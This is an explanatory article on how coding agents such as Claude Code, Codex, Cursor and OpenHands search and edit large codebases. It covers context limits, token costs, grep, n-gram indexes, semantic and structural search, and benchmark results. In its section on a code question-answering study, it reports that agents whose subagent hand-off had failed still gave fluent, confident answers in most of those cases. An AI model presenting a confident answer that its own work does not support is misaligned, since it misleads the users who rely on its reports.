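# How coding agents search and edit large codebases, and where they fail

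## What is a coding agent, and why can it not read the whole codebase?

A coding agent is a language model that calls tools in a loop to search, read, edit and test code until it finishes a task, such as fixing a bug, adding a feature or updating an old library. Claude Code from Anthropic, Codex from OpenAI, the code editor Cursor and the open-source platform OpenHands all work this way. Programmers use them on projects of hundreds of thousands or millions of lines, far more text than a language model can take in at one time. Much of the agents' design follows from this limit.

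A language model is a neural network that continues text. It reads and writes in tokens, which are often short words or pieces of longer ones, so a function name such as `validate_coupon` may take three or four. Its context window is the maximum number of tokens it can process at once. The window must hold the standing instructions, the user's request, the code read so far and the reply in progress. The model retains nothing between calls, so if a file matters at step thirty, its text has to be in the input for that step.

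A model can only write text, so it cannot open a file or run a program on its own. To do either, it writes a tool call, which is text in an agreed structure that names a tool and gives its arguments, such as the terminal and the command to run. A program around the model, called the harness, defines the tools, carries out the calls and decides what text the model receives. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (Bui, 2026) describes the harness of OpenDev, an open-source agent, as the layer that coordinates tools, context, safety checks and saved sessions around the model's reasoning.

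### The loop in OpenHands

OpenHands is a convenient example because its developers have published both the code and the reasoning behind it. *OpenHands* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes agents that act through three general tools, a shell, Python and a web browser, all inside an isolated container so that a bad command cannot damage the user's machine. The developers added special tools only for tasks where a model could not easily write the code itself, such as replacing certain lines of a file. Their minimal example of an agent takes about thirty lines of Python. At each step, it sends the model the system's instructions followed by every earlier action and its result, in order, and turns the reply into the next action.

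*The OpenHands Software Agent SDK* (Wang, Rosenberg et al., 2026) describes rebuilding the OpenHands platform around a log of events that the harness only adds to. When the model returns a tool call, the harness checks the arguments against the tool's definition, runs the tool, and converts the output or error into an "observation" that the model can read. It logs both the call and the observation. If the program crashes, the harness replays the log and continues from the last event.

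Suppose an online shop runs on a program of 1.2 million lines, and its checkout crashes when a customer enters an expired coupon. The user describes the bug in one sentence. The model uses the terminal to search the files for `coupon.percent`, and the harness returns a matching line in `checkout/total.py`. The model opens the lines around it, finds a call to `validate_coupon`, and opens that function in `billing/coupons.py`. The function returns `None`, Python's value for "nothing", when a coupon has expired, and `checkout/total.py` crashes when it tries to read a percentage from that value. The model sends a small edit that adds a check, runs the checkout tests, which pass, and writes a closing message. This takes five or six rounds of the loop.

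Real sessions run longer. Wang, Rosenberg and colleagues replayed 433 recorded sessions in which OpenHands had worked on bug reports, and counted 39,870 events, or about 92 per session. That is roughly 45 rounds of action and observation. A call to the model typically took between 1 and 30 seconds, while saving an event took a fifth of a millisecond, so saving events adds almost nothing to the wait.

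### Twelve million tokens

A line of code is roughly ten tokens, depending on the language and style, so the shop program is about 12 million tokens. Anthropic equates 200,000 tokens with about 500 pages of text. At that rate, the program would fill about 30,000 pages.

Current windows are much smaller. Anthropic's *Models overview* lists one million tokens for each of its four latest models, from Claude Fable 5.2 to the cheaper Haiku 5.5. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, has a window of 1,050,000 tokens, of which at most 922,000 can be input, according to TrustList's *GPT-6.2 Astra* (2026). Any of these models could hold between 90,000 and 100,000 lines of the shop program, which is less than a tenth of it.

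Context windows have grown since older models such as Claude Opus 4.1, which has a window of 200,000 tokens. SiliconANGLE's *Refiant goes where rivals only promised with a 10 million-token AI model* (2026) describes a startup, Refiant, that offers a ten-million-token window and advertises it as large enough for an entire enterprise codebase. The shop program would still exceed that window by two million tokens, without counting the bug report, the test output or the model's reply. But many real projects are smaller. A program of 50,000 lines is about half a million tokens and fits into a one-million-token window, so size alone cannot explain why agents search such a project instead of reading all of it.

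The rest of the explanation is that the harness sends the history again at every step. If a session starts with *b* tokens and each step adds *t* more, then over *n* steps the model reads

*nb* + *t* · *n*(*n* − 1)/2

tokens in total. Take 45 steps, a start of 10,000 tokens and 2,000 more at each step, which are assumed figures for a modest session. The last call contains 98,000 tokens, yet the 45 calls together contain 2.43 million. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* gives a price of $8 per million input tokens, so the input would cost about $19.

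Providers reduce this cost with caching. They store the processed form of any input that has not changed since the last call and charge less to reuse it. Fable 5.2's price for cached input is $0.20 per million tokens, which brings the input cost of the same session to about $1.25, excluding any charge for writing to the cache. Willison (2026), in *GPT‑6.2 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Sol*, called OpenAI's cut in its cached input price, from $1 to $0.40 per million tokens, great news for longer sessions.

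If the agent loaded 900,000 tokens of source code at the start of that session, the code would only just fit in the context window. It would add about $15 with perfect caching and $324 without any, for a repair that may concern a few dozen lines. The difference in cost between loading the code and leaving it out is larger on GPT-6.2 Astra, because OpenAI doubles the input price of any request above 272,000 tokens. The loaded code also goes out of date as soon as the agent edits a file, and models tend to become less accurate as their context fills.

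A large window is still useful. Anthropic reported in *1M context is now generally available for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6* that the harness had to shorten the history less often once Claude Code sessions could use the full million tokens. An agent can then work for longer before it must discard something, but it still can't fit 12 million tokens in its window.

### Three jobs

An agent on a large project therefore works from a small and changing selection of the code. In the shop program, the two functions behind the crash might take up sixty lines, or 600 tokens, one part in 20,000 of the whole. The agent has to find them, usually by searching the files for words, and then keep them in its context window as search results, file excerpts and test output accumulate there.

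The agent also has to make its changes precisely, because writing is more limited than reading. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra can each write at most 128,000 tokens in one reply, about a hundredth of the shop program, and output costs five times as much as uncached input. Rewriting a 3,000-line file to change one line would take about 30,000 tokens and cost $1.20 at Fable 5.2's price, so agents mostly send only the changed lines, with some indication of where they go.

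### How researchers test coding agents

Most tests of coding agents follow the pattern of SWE-bench, which Carlos Jimenez, John Yang and colleagues presented in 2024. They collected 2,294 tasks from twelve open-source Python projects. Each task is based on a change that the project's developers accepted, which resolved a reported issue and added or altered tests. The agent receives a copy of the project as it stood just before that change, along with the text of the issue report, but it cannot see the developers' new tests.

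When the agent stops, the evaluator adds the hidden tests to the project and runs them. The agent gets full credit if the tests that the developers' own fix turned from failing to passing now pass, and the tests that passed before still pass. Otherwise it gets none. If the coupon bug were such a task, a hidden test might check that a basket with an expired coupon is charged at full price. An agent that stopped the crash by setting the total to zero would fail.

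Like the coupon bug, these tasks require small changes to large codebases. The projects in SWE-bench average 438,000 lines outside their tests, or more than four million tokens by the same rule of thumb, while the developers' fixes changed about 33 lines on average. A faulty repair can pass the hidden tests because they cover only what the original developers thought to check, and a sound one can fail if a test requires a detail, such as the wording of an error message, that the report never mentioned. OpenAI therefore paid programmers to screen the tasks, and in 2024 it released 500 of the sounder ones as SWE-bench Verified, which became the standard set.

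A score on this benchmark depends on both the model and the harness. When Wang, Rosenberg and colleagues ran Claude Sonnet 4.5 in two versions of the OpenHands harness, it solved 64.6% of the tasks in the old version and 72.8% in the new one. They credit the gain to the new harness's support for extended thinking, in which the model writes out its reasoning before it acts. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 68.0% in both versions. Their best result was 76.6%, with Claude Opus 4.5.

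Models have since come close to the maximum score. LLM Stats' *Model Comparison* lists 80.9% for Opus 4.5 and 95.0% for the later Claude Fable 5. At 95%, only 25 of the 500 tasks remain unsolved, and some of those may have faulty tests. A lead of one percentage point is only five tasks, which could be due to chance. The models may also have seen the answers in training, because the projects and the developers' fixes are public and the fixes are older than the benchmark. GPT-6.2 Astra's knowledge cutoff is May 2026, so its training data may well include them.

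Developers have moved to harder sets. Anthropic's results for Fable 5.2 leave out SWE-bench and report two newer coding benchmarks, FrontierCode 2.0 and FrontierSWE v2:

| Model | FrontierCode 2.0 | FrontierSWE v2 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 49.1% | 69.9% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5% | 62.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.8% | 65.5% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 41.1% | 61.2% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 32.4% | 56.3% |

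On FrontierCode 2.0, the strongest of these models fails about half the tasks, and Fable 5.2 and its immediate predecessor are nearly 17 points apart. Opus 5.5 places second on one of the two sets and GPT-6 Astra on the other.

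## How does an agent find code by searching text?

A coding agent finds most of the code it needs by searching the project's files for text with grep or a faster program like it. Grep prints every line that matches a pattern, which can be plain text or a regular expression. In a regular expression, some characters have special meanings. For example, a dot matches any character, and `coupon|voucher` matches either word. Most agents use ripgrep (`rg`), which is much faster than grep and skips files that the project's `.gitignore` excludes, which are often logs and generated code.

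### The coupon bug in six commands

Suppose checkout in the shop program fails when a customer enters an expired coupon, and the bug report quotes Python's error message, "'NoneType' object has no attribute 'percent'". A careful agent might run six commands before it edits anything. It starts by listing the top directory.

```
$ ls
billing  catalog  checkout  README.md  shipping  tests  web
```

Billing and checkout have their own directories, and the tests are separate from the code, so the model can now judge later matches partly by their paths. Next it searches for the error text.

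```
$ rg -n "has no attribute 'percent'"
```

This prints nothing, because Python composes the message while the program runs and it isn't in the source. The shop's own code evidently doesn't write this message, so the only word in it that a shop programmer must have typed is `percent`. The report is about a coupon, so the model guesses which expression failed.

```
$ rg -n "coupon\.percent"
checkout/total.py:212:        discount = subtotal * coupon.percent / 100
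```

The backslash makes the pattern match a literal dot; without it, the pattern would also match `coupon_percent`. The model now has a file and a line number, but only because the programmer named the variable `coupon`. If the name had been `promo`, the search would have found nothing, and the model would have needed a broader pattern, such as `\.percent`. One line is not enough to explain a crash, so the model opens the lines around it.

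```
$ sed -n '205,215p' checkout/total.py

def order_total(basket, code):
    subtotal = sum(item.price for item in basket)
    discount = 0
    if code:
        coupon = validate_coupon(code)
        discount = subtotal * coupon.percent / 100
    return subtotal - discount

```

The coupon comes from `validate_coupon`, and the next line uses it without checking it. In Python, `def` starts a function definition, so a search for `def validate_coupon` skips the calls to the function. The option `-A 4` also prints the four lines after the match.

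```
$ rg -n -A 4 "def validate_coupon"
billing/coupons.py:48:def validate_coupon(code):
billing/coupons.py-49-    coupon = load_coupon(code)
billing/coupons.py-50-    if coupon.expires < date.today():
billing/coupons.py-51-        return None
billing/coupons.py-52-    return coupon
```

An expired coupon produces `None`, which has no percentage. The model could repair either function, and the tests help it choose.

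```
$ rg -n -A 1 "expired" tests/
tests/test_coupons.py:31:def test_expired_coupon_returns_none():
tests/test_coupons.py-32-    assert validate_coupon("SPRING19") is None
```

The shop's developers wrote a test that requires `None` here, so the model should leave `validate_coupon` unchanged and add the missing check in `checkout/total.py`. The six commands returned twenty lines from a program of 1.2 million lines.

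This is agentic search, in which the model reads each result before it chooses the next query. The model can send queries together when they don't depend on each other, like the first two commands above. OpenAI's *Codex Prompting Guide*, written for developers who build on GPT-5.3-Codex, contains a standard prompt that instructs the model to batch its searches and file reads wherever it can.

### What each product offers

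A harness can let the model type search commands into a terminal or give it a dedicated search tool with fixed parameters. OpenHands provides a terminal, where a model can run all six commands as written. The terminal keeps its state between commands, so after `cd checkout` the next search starts in that directory. Developers can also add a dedicated search tool. The OpenHands documentation uses a grep tool as its example of a custom tool, with a pattern, a directory and an optional filter on file names as parameters.

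Codex also searches through the shell. OpenAI's prompt tells the model to prefer ripgrep (`rg`) for text and `rg --files` for file names, and to use other commands if `rg` is missing. *File Search*, a chapter that compares the source code of Codex and Claude Code, adds that Codex does not ship its own copy of ripgrep, so on a machine without it, the model's first search fails with a "command not found" error and the model has to try grep. The chapter also reports that the Codex source contains tests for a built-in grep tool but not the tool itself.

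Claude Code used to search with two dedicated tools, Grep for file contents and Glob for file names. Both ran ripgrep, and the prompt forbade the model to call `grep` or `rg` in the shell. According to Anthropic's *Tools reference*, both tools are now off by default on macOS, Linux and the Linux subsystem for Windows. There the model runs `find` and `grep` in the shell, and Claude Code substitutes two faster programs, bfs and ugrep, under those names. Users on these systems can restore Grep and Glob by naming them when they start a session. On Windows itself, Glob is still on by default.

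Cursor has gone furthest in building its own search engine, Instant Grep, which accepts full regular expressions and looks patterns up in an index. Cursor's *Semantic & agentic search* gives `import.*PaymentService` as an example of a pattern the agent might construct to trace references across files. Cursor has wound down its search by meaning, so the agent now searches only with Instant Grep.

All of these harnesses have to keep a search with too many matches from filling the context window. The word `coupon` might appear on 3,000 lines of the shop program. If each line and its file path take 80 characters together, the result is 240,000 characters, or about 60,000 tokens. The harnesses with published limits cut off such a result far earlier.

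| Tool | Most text returned at once | What happens to the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Codex, shell | 10,000 tokens | The harness removes the middle and keeps the start and end |
| Claude Code, shell command that succeeds | About 30,000 characters | The harness saves the output to a file and shows its path and a short preview |
| Claude Code, shell command that fails | About 10,000 characters | The harness keeps the start and end |
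| Claude Code, Grep | 250 results, 500 characters per line | The model can ask for the next results |
| Claude Code, Glob | 100 file names | A flag marks the list as incomplete |
| Claude Code, Read | 25,000 tokens | The model reads the file in pages |
| Cursor, shell | 20,000 characters | The harness saves a full copy only from 40,000 characters |

OpenAI recommends the Codex figure to developers who build their own harness, because it matches what the model saw in training. The two Grep limits come from *File Search*, and the other Claude Code limits come from Anthropic. The Cursor row relies on *The 20k-40k character loss zone for the Shell tool*, a user's bug report about a June 2026 version of Cursor's command-line agent. In that version, an output of 30,000 characters would lose a third of its text, and the agent would have no copy to go back to. Another user, charles, complained about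 the cap in the forum post *20k command result limit is far too little*, and Cursor's staff answered that long terminal output confuses agents and uses up tokens.

The limits favor narrow searches. Grep in Claude Code returns only file names by default, so a model can first find which files mention `coupon` and then request the matching lines from two or three of them. It can also request a count of matches per file, which returns less text than the matching lines would.

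### Why grep suits a language model

Grep needs no preparation, so an agent can search a project it has just downloaded, in any programming language, even if the code is unfinished and doesn't compile. *File Search* found that neither Codex nor Claude Code builds an index of the project, and explains that they rely on fast search instead. Ripgrep reads about two gigabytes per second from a modern solid-state drive, so it can search most projects in less than a second, while an index takes time to build and goes out of date when files change.

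Grep also reads the current contents of the files. After renaming a function, the agent can immediately search for the new name to find every place that already uses it, or for the old name to find the places it still needs to change.

The main weakness of grep for a human reader is that it doesn't rank matches by relevance. A search for `percent` in the shop program would return tax rates, shipping surcharges and the widths of web page columns, in no useful order. A model can dismiss most of these from the path and the matching line alone, but at 25 tokens per match, 250 results take up more than 6,000 tokens, and the harness sends them again at every later step.

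Missing results are more dangerous than extra ones, because a model that gets an empty result may conclude that the code does not exist. Before version 2.1.208, Claude Code's Grep tool reported "No files found" when ripgrep had rejected the pattern as invalid, even if the text was there. Code is full of characters that may need escaping in a regular expression. To find `interface{}` in a Go program, for example, the model has to write `interface\{\}`. The tool now returns ripgrep's error message, so the model can correct the pattern and search again. Ignored files cause a similar problem. If the shop generated its price tables with a script and listed them in `.gitignore`, ripgrep would skip them unless the model named the file directly.

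### When a scan takes fifteen seconds

Ripgrep has to read every file that its ignore rules and the model's command do not exclude, though on most projects the delay is too short to notice. Marti's *Fast regex search*, a post on Cursor's research blog, reports that the company routinely sees ripgrep searches take more than 15 seconds for customers with very large shared codebases. Such a search can take as long as the call to the model, doubling the length of a step.

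Few projects are large enough for that. At four bytes per token, the shop program's 12 million tokens come to about 48 megabytes, which would take about a fortieth of a second to scan at two gigabytes per second. A 15-second scan at that speed would cover 30 gigabytes, or more than 600 shop programs. Slow storage can cause the same delay with less text. Some companies keep their largest projects on file systems that fetch each file over the network when a program first opens it, so a full scan has to download the project.

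An index lets a search tool avoid reading most of the files. The usual kind is an inverted index, which stores, for each term, a list of the files that contain it, called a posting list. Search engines for ordinary text use words as terms. This works badly for code because a regular expression can begin or end in the middle of a word and can include punctuation. GitHub's old code search split code into words, and users could not search it with regular expressions.

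The classic solution uses trigrams, the overlapping three-character sequences in a text. The word `coupon` has four: `cou`, `oup`, `upo` and `pon`. Three characters is a compromise, giving about 17 million possible sequences if each character is a single byte. There are only 65,536 possible pairs, so each pair would have an enormous posting list, while the more than four billion possible sequences of four would make the table of terms unwieldy.

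Of four files in the shop program, the first two contain the word `coupon`. The third is an anniversary email template that contains "couple" and "upon" but not `coupon`, and the fourth contains "country".

| Trigram | Files that contain it |
|---|---|
| `cou` | `billing/coupons.py`, `checkout/total.py`, `emails/anniversary.txt`, `shipping/address.py` |
| `oup` | `billing/coupons.py`, `checkout/total.py`, `emails/anniversary.txt` |
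| `upo` | `billing/coupons.py`, `checkout/total.py`, `emails/anniversary.txt` |
| `pon` | `billing/coupons.py`, `checkout/total.py`, `emails/anniversary.txt` |

To find `coupon`, the search engine fetches the four lists and keeps the files that appear in all of them. That rules out `shipping/address.py` without opening it. The email template remains because "couple" contains the first two trigrams and "upon" contains the other two. The engine then opens the three remaining files and runs the real pattern over their text, which eliminates the template. This final check makes the method safe, because the index can include a file that has no match, which adds some reading, but does not leave out a file that has one.

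Regular expressions take more work. For `coupon|voucher`, the engine looks up each word separately and merges the two sets of files. The pattern `coupon\.percent` matches the 14-character string `coupon.percent`, so the engine can use 12 trigrams. If the model omits the backslash, the dot matches any character, and the engine can use only the nine trigrams within `coupon` and `percent`. A pattern such as `x.y` has no three fixed characters in a row, so the engine can't use a trigram index and must read everything.

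If the engine looks up only a few trigrams from a long pattern, too many files survive to the final check. If it looks up all of them, it may have to load dozens or hundreds of posting lists, and Marti warns that this can be as slow as scanning the files. Engineers on a GitHub research project stored two extra bytes with every entry, one recording which characters follow the trigram in that file and the other recording roughly where it occurs. With these, an engine can often detect that `oup` and `upo` are never neighbors in the email template. But longer files set more of the bits, and once every bit is set, the bytes can no longer rule out the file.

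### Sparse n-grams

Cursor chose another method, sparse n-grams, which ClickHouse, a database, and GitHub's newer code search also use. An n-gram is a sequence of any number of characters. The method gives every pair of adjacent characters a fixed weight, and it stores a sequence only if the weight of its first pair and the weight of its last pair are both greater than every weight in between. Here are invented weights for `coupon`:

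| Pair | `co` | `ou` | `up` | `po` | `on` |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 8 | 3 | 5 | 2 | 9 |

The whole word `coupon` qualifies because its outer pairs weigh 8 and 9 and the heaviest pair inside weighs 5. `coup` also qualifies, with 8 and 5 at the ends and 3 inside, as does `upon`. `oupo` does not qualify because its outer pairs weigh 3 and 2 and the pair between them weighs 5. All four trigrams qualify because they have no pair in the middle. The index therefore stores seven sequences for `coupon`, compared with four in a trigram index.

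The extra storage reduces the work needed at search time. Because the weights are fixed, the engine can work out from the query alone which sequences the index must contain, and it looks up only the longest ones that cover the query. For `coupon`, that is the word itself, so the engine reads one posting list instead of four. This lookup excludes the email template, which contains `coup` and `upon` but never `coupon`. Other queries split into several sequences, which might occur far apart in a file, so the engine still needs the final check.

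Any fixed rule for the weights will work, but some work better. Cursor's engineers gave the heaviest weights to the rarest pairs, using a table of how often each pair occurs in a large collection of open-source code. Sequences then tend to begin and end at unusual pairs, so fewer sequences are needed to cover a query and each occurs in fewer files.

### Where Cursor keeps the index

Cursor builds and searches the index on the user's computer because the final check needs the files, which are already there. A server would need its own copy of the code or would have to send the list of candidates back to the user's machine, and either way the network would delay each search. Keeping the index local also avoids storing customers' code elsewhere.

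The index consists of two files. One holds all the posting lists, one after another. The other is a sorted table that gives each n-gram's hash (a short number computed from its text) and the position of its posting list in the first file. Cursor keeps only the table in memory. To look up `coupon`, it computes the hash, finds it in the table by binary search, and reads the list at the position given. If two n-grams share a hash, their lists merge and Cursor checks a few unnecessary files.

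An agent's search index has to be current. If an agent adds a function called `coupon_rate` and then searches for it, an index built that morning would return nothing, and the agent might waste many steps looking for its own work. Cursor therefore bases its index on a commit (a version of the project saved in Git) and keeps later edits by the user and the agent as a layer on top, so it only has to account for what has changed since that commit.

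Cursor's staff gave more details in the company forum thread *What do you think about Cursor removing the codebase indexing settings?*, where a user, Alphayellowcat, had asked about the end of search by meaning. The index is stored in the project's `.git` folder and takes up about half as much space as the source it covers, so the shop program's would be around 24 megabytes. Cursor rebuilds it when the files have drifted far from the indexed commit, for example after a switch to another branch. In a project without Git, the agent uses plain ripgrep instead. The staff also said that Instant Grep is fast enough for the agent to try several search words at once, so it does not rely on a single one.

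### Can a narrower search replace the index?

Many programmers doubted that the index was necessary when Cursor described it. Ripgrep can limit a search to certain folders or file types, and they asked how often anyone needs to search hundreds of millions of lines with no restriction at all. The saving can be large. If `billing` and `checkout` made up one percent of a 30-gigabyte project, the command

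```
$ rg -n "coupon\.percent" billing checkout
```

would take about 0.15 seconds instead of 15, with nothing to build or store. Dmitriy Kovalenko, who wrote a competing search tool, also objected that Cursor's comparison with ripgrep left out the cost of creating the index. Kovalenko put that cost at about four minutes and a gigabyte for Chromium, the very large open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser.

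Marti reports that search time is most noticeable when an agent investigates a bug. The objection is weaker in that case, because the agent often does not yet know which folder matters. The shop program's directory names indicated where to look, but names like `core`, `common` and `services` would not have. Some searches must cover the whole codebase even when the agent knows the project well. For example, before changing what `validate_coupon` returns, the agent needs to find every call to that function, and a search limited to `billing` and `checkout` would miss a call in `web`.

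## Is text search better than search by meaning or by program structure?

Grep finds only text the model can already spell out. Semantic search takes a description in ordinary language and looks for code with a similar meaning. Structural search follows the links between parts of a program, such as which function calls which. Published tests disagree about how much either method adds to grep. When strong models repair bugs, grep alone comes close to the best results. Semantic search has helped small models more, and a combined index has helped agents find the right files for changes that span several files. Cursor, which had promoted semantic search heavily, dropped it in the summer of 2026.

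### Search by meaning

To build a semantic index, a program cuts every file into chunks of perhaps a few dozen lines, preferably between functions, because half a function makes little sense on its own. A neural network called an embedding model then converts each chunk into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists.

When the agent sends a query, the same model converts the query, and the search engine returns the chunks with the closest embeddings, its nearest neighbors. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity. For a query *q* and a chunk *c*, it is

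cos(*q*, *c*) = (*q* · *c*) / (|*q*| |*c*|)

where *q* · *c* is the sum of the products of matching numbers, and |*q*| is the square root of the sum of the squares of *q*. Lists that point in the same direction score 1, and unrelated lists score near 0.

Suppose a shop employee reports that people with an out-of-date voucher can't pay, and leaves out the error message. The model asks the index for code that rejects out-of-date vouchers. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers or more, but three are enough to show the calculation. If the query's embedding is (0.9, 0.4, 0.1), three chunks with invented embeddings score as follows:

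| Chunk | Embedding | Similarity to the query |
|---|---|---|
| `validate_gift_card` | (0.9, 0.3, 0.2) | 0.99 |
| `validate_coupon` | (0.8, 0.5, 0.2) | 0.98 |
| `format_address` | (0.1, 0.3, 0.9) | 0.32 |

The search finds `validate_coupon` even though its code contains neither "voucher" nor "out-of-date", so a grep for either would miss it. But a gift card function that does almost the same job scores slightly higher. Large projects contain many functions that resemble one another, and the search engine returns the ones most similar to the query, whether or not they matter to the task.

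The engine can compare a query with every chunk of the shop program. At 40 lines per chunk, the program has about 30,000 chunks. With 1,536 numbers per embedding, a common size, the embeddings take up about 180 megabytes, nearly four times as much as the source code. Collections of many millions of chunks need a shortcut. *On Accelerating Grounded Code Development for Research* (Ganji, 2026) describes one that sorts the embeddings into clusters and searches only those nearest to the query. With 10 million embeddings in 65,536 clusters, a search of 32 clusters examines about 5,000 embeddings. The best match may be in a cluster the engine skipped.

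The index also has to keep up with edits. In *Securely indexing large codebases*, Stribling explains how Cursor managed this when its servers held the index and the code was on the user's computer. Cursor hashed each file, then hashed each folder from the hashes of its contents, forming a Merkle tree. An edit to `billing/coupons.py` changes the hashes of that file, of `billing` and of the whole project, while those of `checkout` and `web` stay the same. To find changes, the computer and the server compared the project's hash, then checked only the folders whose hashes differed. Without the tree, a project of 50,000 files would have to send about 3.2 megabytes of names and hashes at every update. Cursor then computed new embeddings only for chunks whose text had changed.

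The first build of the index took much longer. In the slowest one percent of projects, users waited about four hours or more before they could search. Copies of a project within one company are 92% similar on average, so Cursor began reusing a colleague's index for new users, which cut the four-hour wait to 21 seconds.

Grep is better when the agent needs a complete list, such as every call to `validate_coupon`, because it prints every line that contains the name. A semantic search returns only the closest chunks, perhaps ten. It may miss a call inside a long function in `web`, because most of the chunk containing that call concerns page layout.

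### Search by program structure

Structural search uses facts that a program extracts by parsing the code. A call graph records which functions call which. For the shop program, it would have arrows from `order_total` to `validate_coupon` and from `validate_coupon` to `load_coupon`. A language server is the program behind the "go to definition" and "find all references" commands in code editors, and an agent can query it about one name at a time.

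If a file in `web` imports `validate_coupon` as `check_code`, a grep for `validate_coupon` finds the import line but none of the calls below it. A language server also finds the calls. It can also distinguish functions that share a name. If forty classes in the shop program each have an `apply` method, grep returns calls to all of them, while a language server returns only calls to the coupon version, as far as it can work out the types.

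Grep finds uses of a function that a parser misses. A nightly job might name `billing.coupons.validate_coupon` in a configuration file and load the function while the program runs. The call graph would have no arrow for it, but a text search would find the line. Structural tools also need a parser for each programming language and a function to start from, and the employee's report about vouchers doesn't name one.

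An agent can have several of these tools. A fork of the open-source agent Crush, published on git.secluded.site, prompts the model to use grep for exact text, a language server for references to a symbol, and a subagent for a concept whose location is unknown.

### Cursor's reversal

In November 2025, when Cursor's agent had both grep and semantic search, *Improving agent with semantic search*, by Heule, Jia and Jain, reported two tests of what semantic search added. One used Cursor Context Bench, the company's own set of questions about codebases with known answers. Semantic search made agents 12.5% more accurate on average, with gains from 6.5% to 23.5% depending on the model. The news site aigazine gives the gains as 23.5% for Cursor's own Composer, 14.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 6.5% for GPT-5.

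The other test compared two groups of Cursor users who worked with the same model, but only one group's agent had semantic search. That group kept 0.3% more of the agent's code, and 2.6% more in projects of 1,000 files or more. The group without it sent 2.2% more follow-up requests that showed dissatisfaction. These effects are small partly because the test counted every request, including those that needed no search.

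Cursor had trained its own embedding model on records of past agent sessions. A language model ranked code by how much it would have helped at each step, and the embedding model learned to reproduce the rankings. Heule and colleagues concluded that grep and semantic search worked best together. Stribling later called semantic search "one of the biggest drivers of agent performance." In May 2026, Cursor's documentation still described using semantic search for questions about behavior, such as how an app handles failed payments, and grep to fill in the details.

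Semantic search disappeared from Cursor that summer. Tech Dev Notes' *Cursor Docs* (2026), a log of documentation changes, lists its removal from the agent's capabilities on July 8. In the forum thread *Delete index button disappeared*, a user with a version built on July 23 asked where the button had gone, and staff replied that they had removed it on purpose. In August, Ullatil (2026) reported the missing index as a bug in *Codebase Indexing not working in v 3.12 onwards* and then could not find a release note about it. Cursor's current documentation page, *Search*, describes Instant Grep and a subagent for exploring code.

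By late August the staff had written in the thread Alphayellowcat started that models had become so good at searching with grep that the semantic index no longer helped meaningfully. One user objected that searches would get worse when the person asking doesn't know what a concept is called in the code. For example, someone might ask "Where do we handle DTC ship updates?" without knowing that the code is in `ShippedProcessor`. The user wrote that an agent can guess words to search for, but that this takes extra turns and fails more often in projects with inconsistent names. The staff answered that current models had handled such requests well in testing, because the agent tries several candidate words in parallel, lists directories and reads files to refine the search.

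The reply is convincing for that example, since a search for `ship` that ignores capital letters would find `ShippedProcessor`. It would be less convincing in a project whose programmers called shipments "handoffs." The staff gave no figures, so Cursor's published numbers still support keeping both tools, as Alphayellowcat had suggested. But those numbers come from 2025 models, and GPT-5 gained the least. Cursor may also have considered more than accuracy, since it no longer has to compute embeddings of its customers' code or store them on its servers.

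vadim-blog's *Claude Code Doesn't Index Your Codebase. Here's What It Does Instead* quotes a Claude engineer as saying that agentic search outperformed the indexed search in an early version of Claude Code "by a lot." GitHub, however, added semantic search to Copilot's coding agent. Its *Copilot coding agent works faster with semantic code search* reports that tasks took 2% less time with no change in quality. GitLab's *Semantic Code Search* describes a similar tool that GitLab's agents and other AI products can call.

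### Answering questions and fixing bugs

The strongest published result for semantic search comes from a study of answering questions about code. *Deep Agentic Search for Repository-Level Code Question Answering* (Rafiei Oskooei, Ilci and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on 720 questions about 15 open-source Python projects, running each model in two kinds of agent. One agent searched a semantic index and could also read files and look up the directory structure. The other planned the work and sent a subagent with its own context window to search with grep and report back. Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the answers. On a sample of 800 answers, its verdict matched the majority of three software engineers 84% of the time.

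The agents with the index answered 65.2% of the questions correctly, compared with 46.2% for the agents that used grep through a subagent. A correct answer cost $0.32 with the index and $0.74 with grep.

| Model | Semantic index | Grep by subagent | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 48.4% | 42.8% | 5.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54.2% | 44.2% | 10.0 |
| Qwen3-235B | 68.8% | 58.2% | 10.6 |
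| Gemini 3 Flash | 89.3% | 39.7% | 49.6 |

Semantic search did better with every model, but much of its average lead comes from Gemini 3 Flash. Across the other three models, the lead is about nine points.

The test also changed both the search method and the use of delegation, because no agent in it searched with grep directly. Rafiei Oskooei and colleagues traced 414 of the grep agents' 990 failures, or 41.8%, to the hand-off between the planner and its subagent. In 91% of these, the agent still gave a fluent, confident answer. Without the hand-off failures, the grep agents would have failed 576 times, fewer than the 631 failures of the agents with an index. Some of those questions would have gone wrong anyway, so 576 is too low, but the comparison suggests that delegation caused much of the gap. The test also used fixed copies of the projects, so the index never went out of date.

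Grep works better for bug reports because they often contain an error message or a function name to search for. jxnl.co's *Why Grep Beat Embeddings in Our SWE-Bench Agent (Lessons from Augment)* reports a conversation with Colin Flaherty, whose team at the coding-tool company Augment built an agent that topped the SWE-bench Verified ranking. The team tried several embedding tools but found that search was not the bottleneck, because grep and find were sufficient. When a search failed, the agent kept trying others until it found the code. Flaherty warned that the benchmark's projects are smaller than many real codebases, and that a good engineer could solve 90% of its problems in under an hour.

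Embeddings also cope poorly with bug reports. *CORE-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested embedding models without an agent, scoring each out of 100 on how high it ranked the right code among its first ten results. Qwen3-Embedding-8B scored 71.7 on traditional code search tasks, such as matching a description to a function. It scored only 20.3 when it had to find the code that developers changed in response to a report or request, and 32.8 after training on past changes from GitHub. A bug report describes a symptom, and the faulty code may have little in common with that description. An agent can send a better query after a poor result, so these scores understate what semantic search can do inside an agent.

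Grep has also beaten a structural tool at locating bugs. LocAgent lets a model search a graph of a project's files, classes and functions and the links between them. *How Much Static Structure Do Code Agents Need?* (Lin, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared it with Codex, which searched with grep, on 274 SWE-bench tasks, using the same model for both. Each agent had to name the functions that needed changing, and it succeeded if its first five included every function the developers had changed. Codex succeeded on 83.2% of the tasks and LocAgent on 59.5%.

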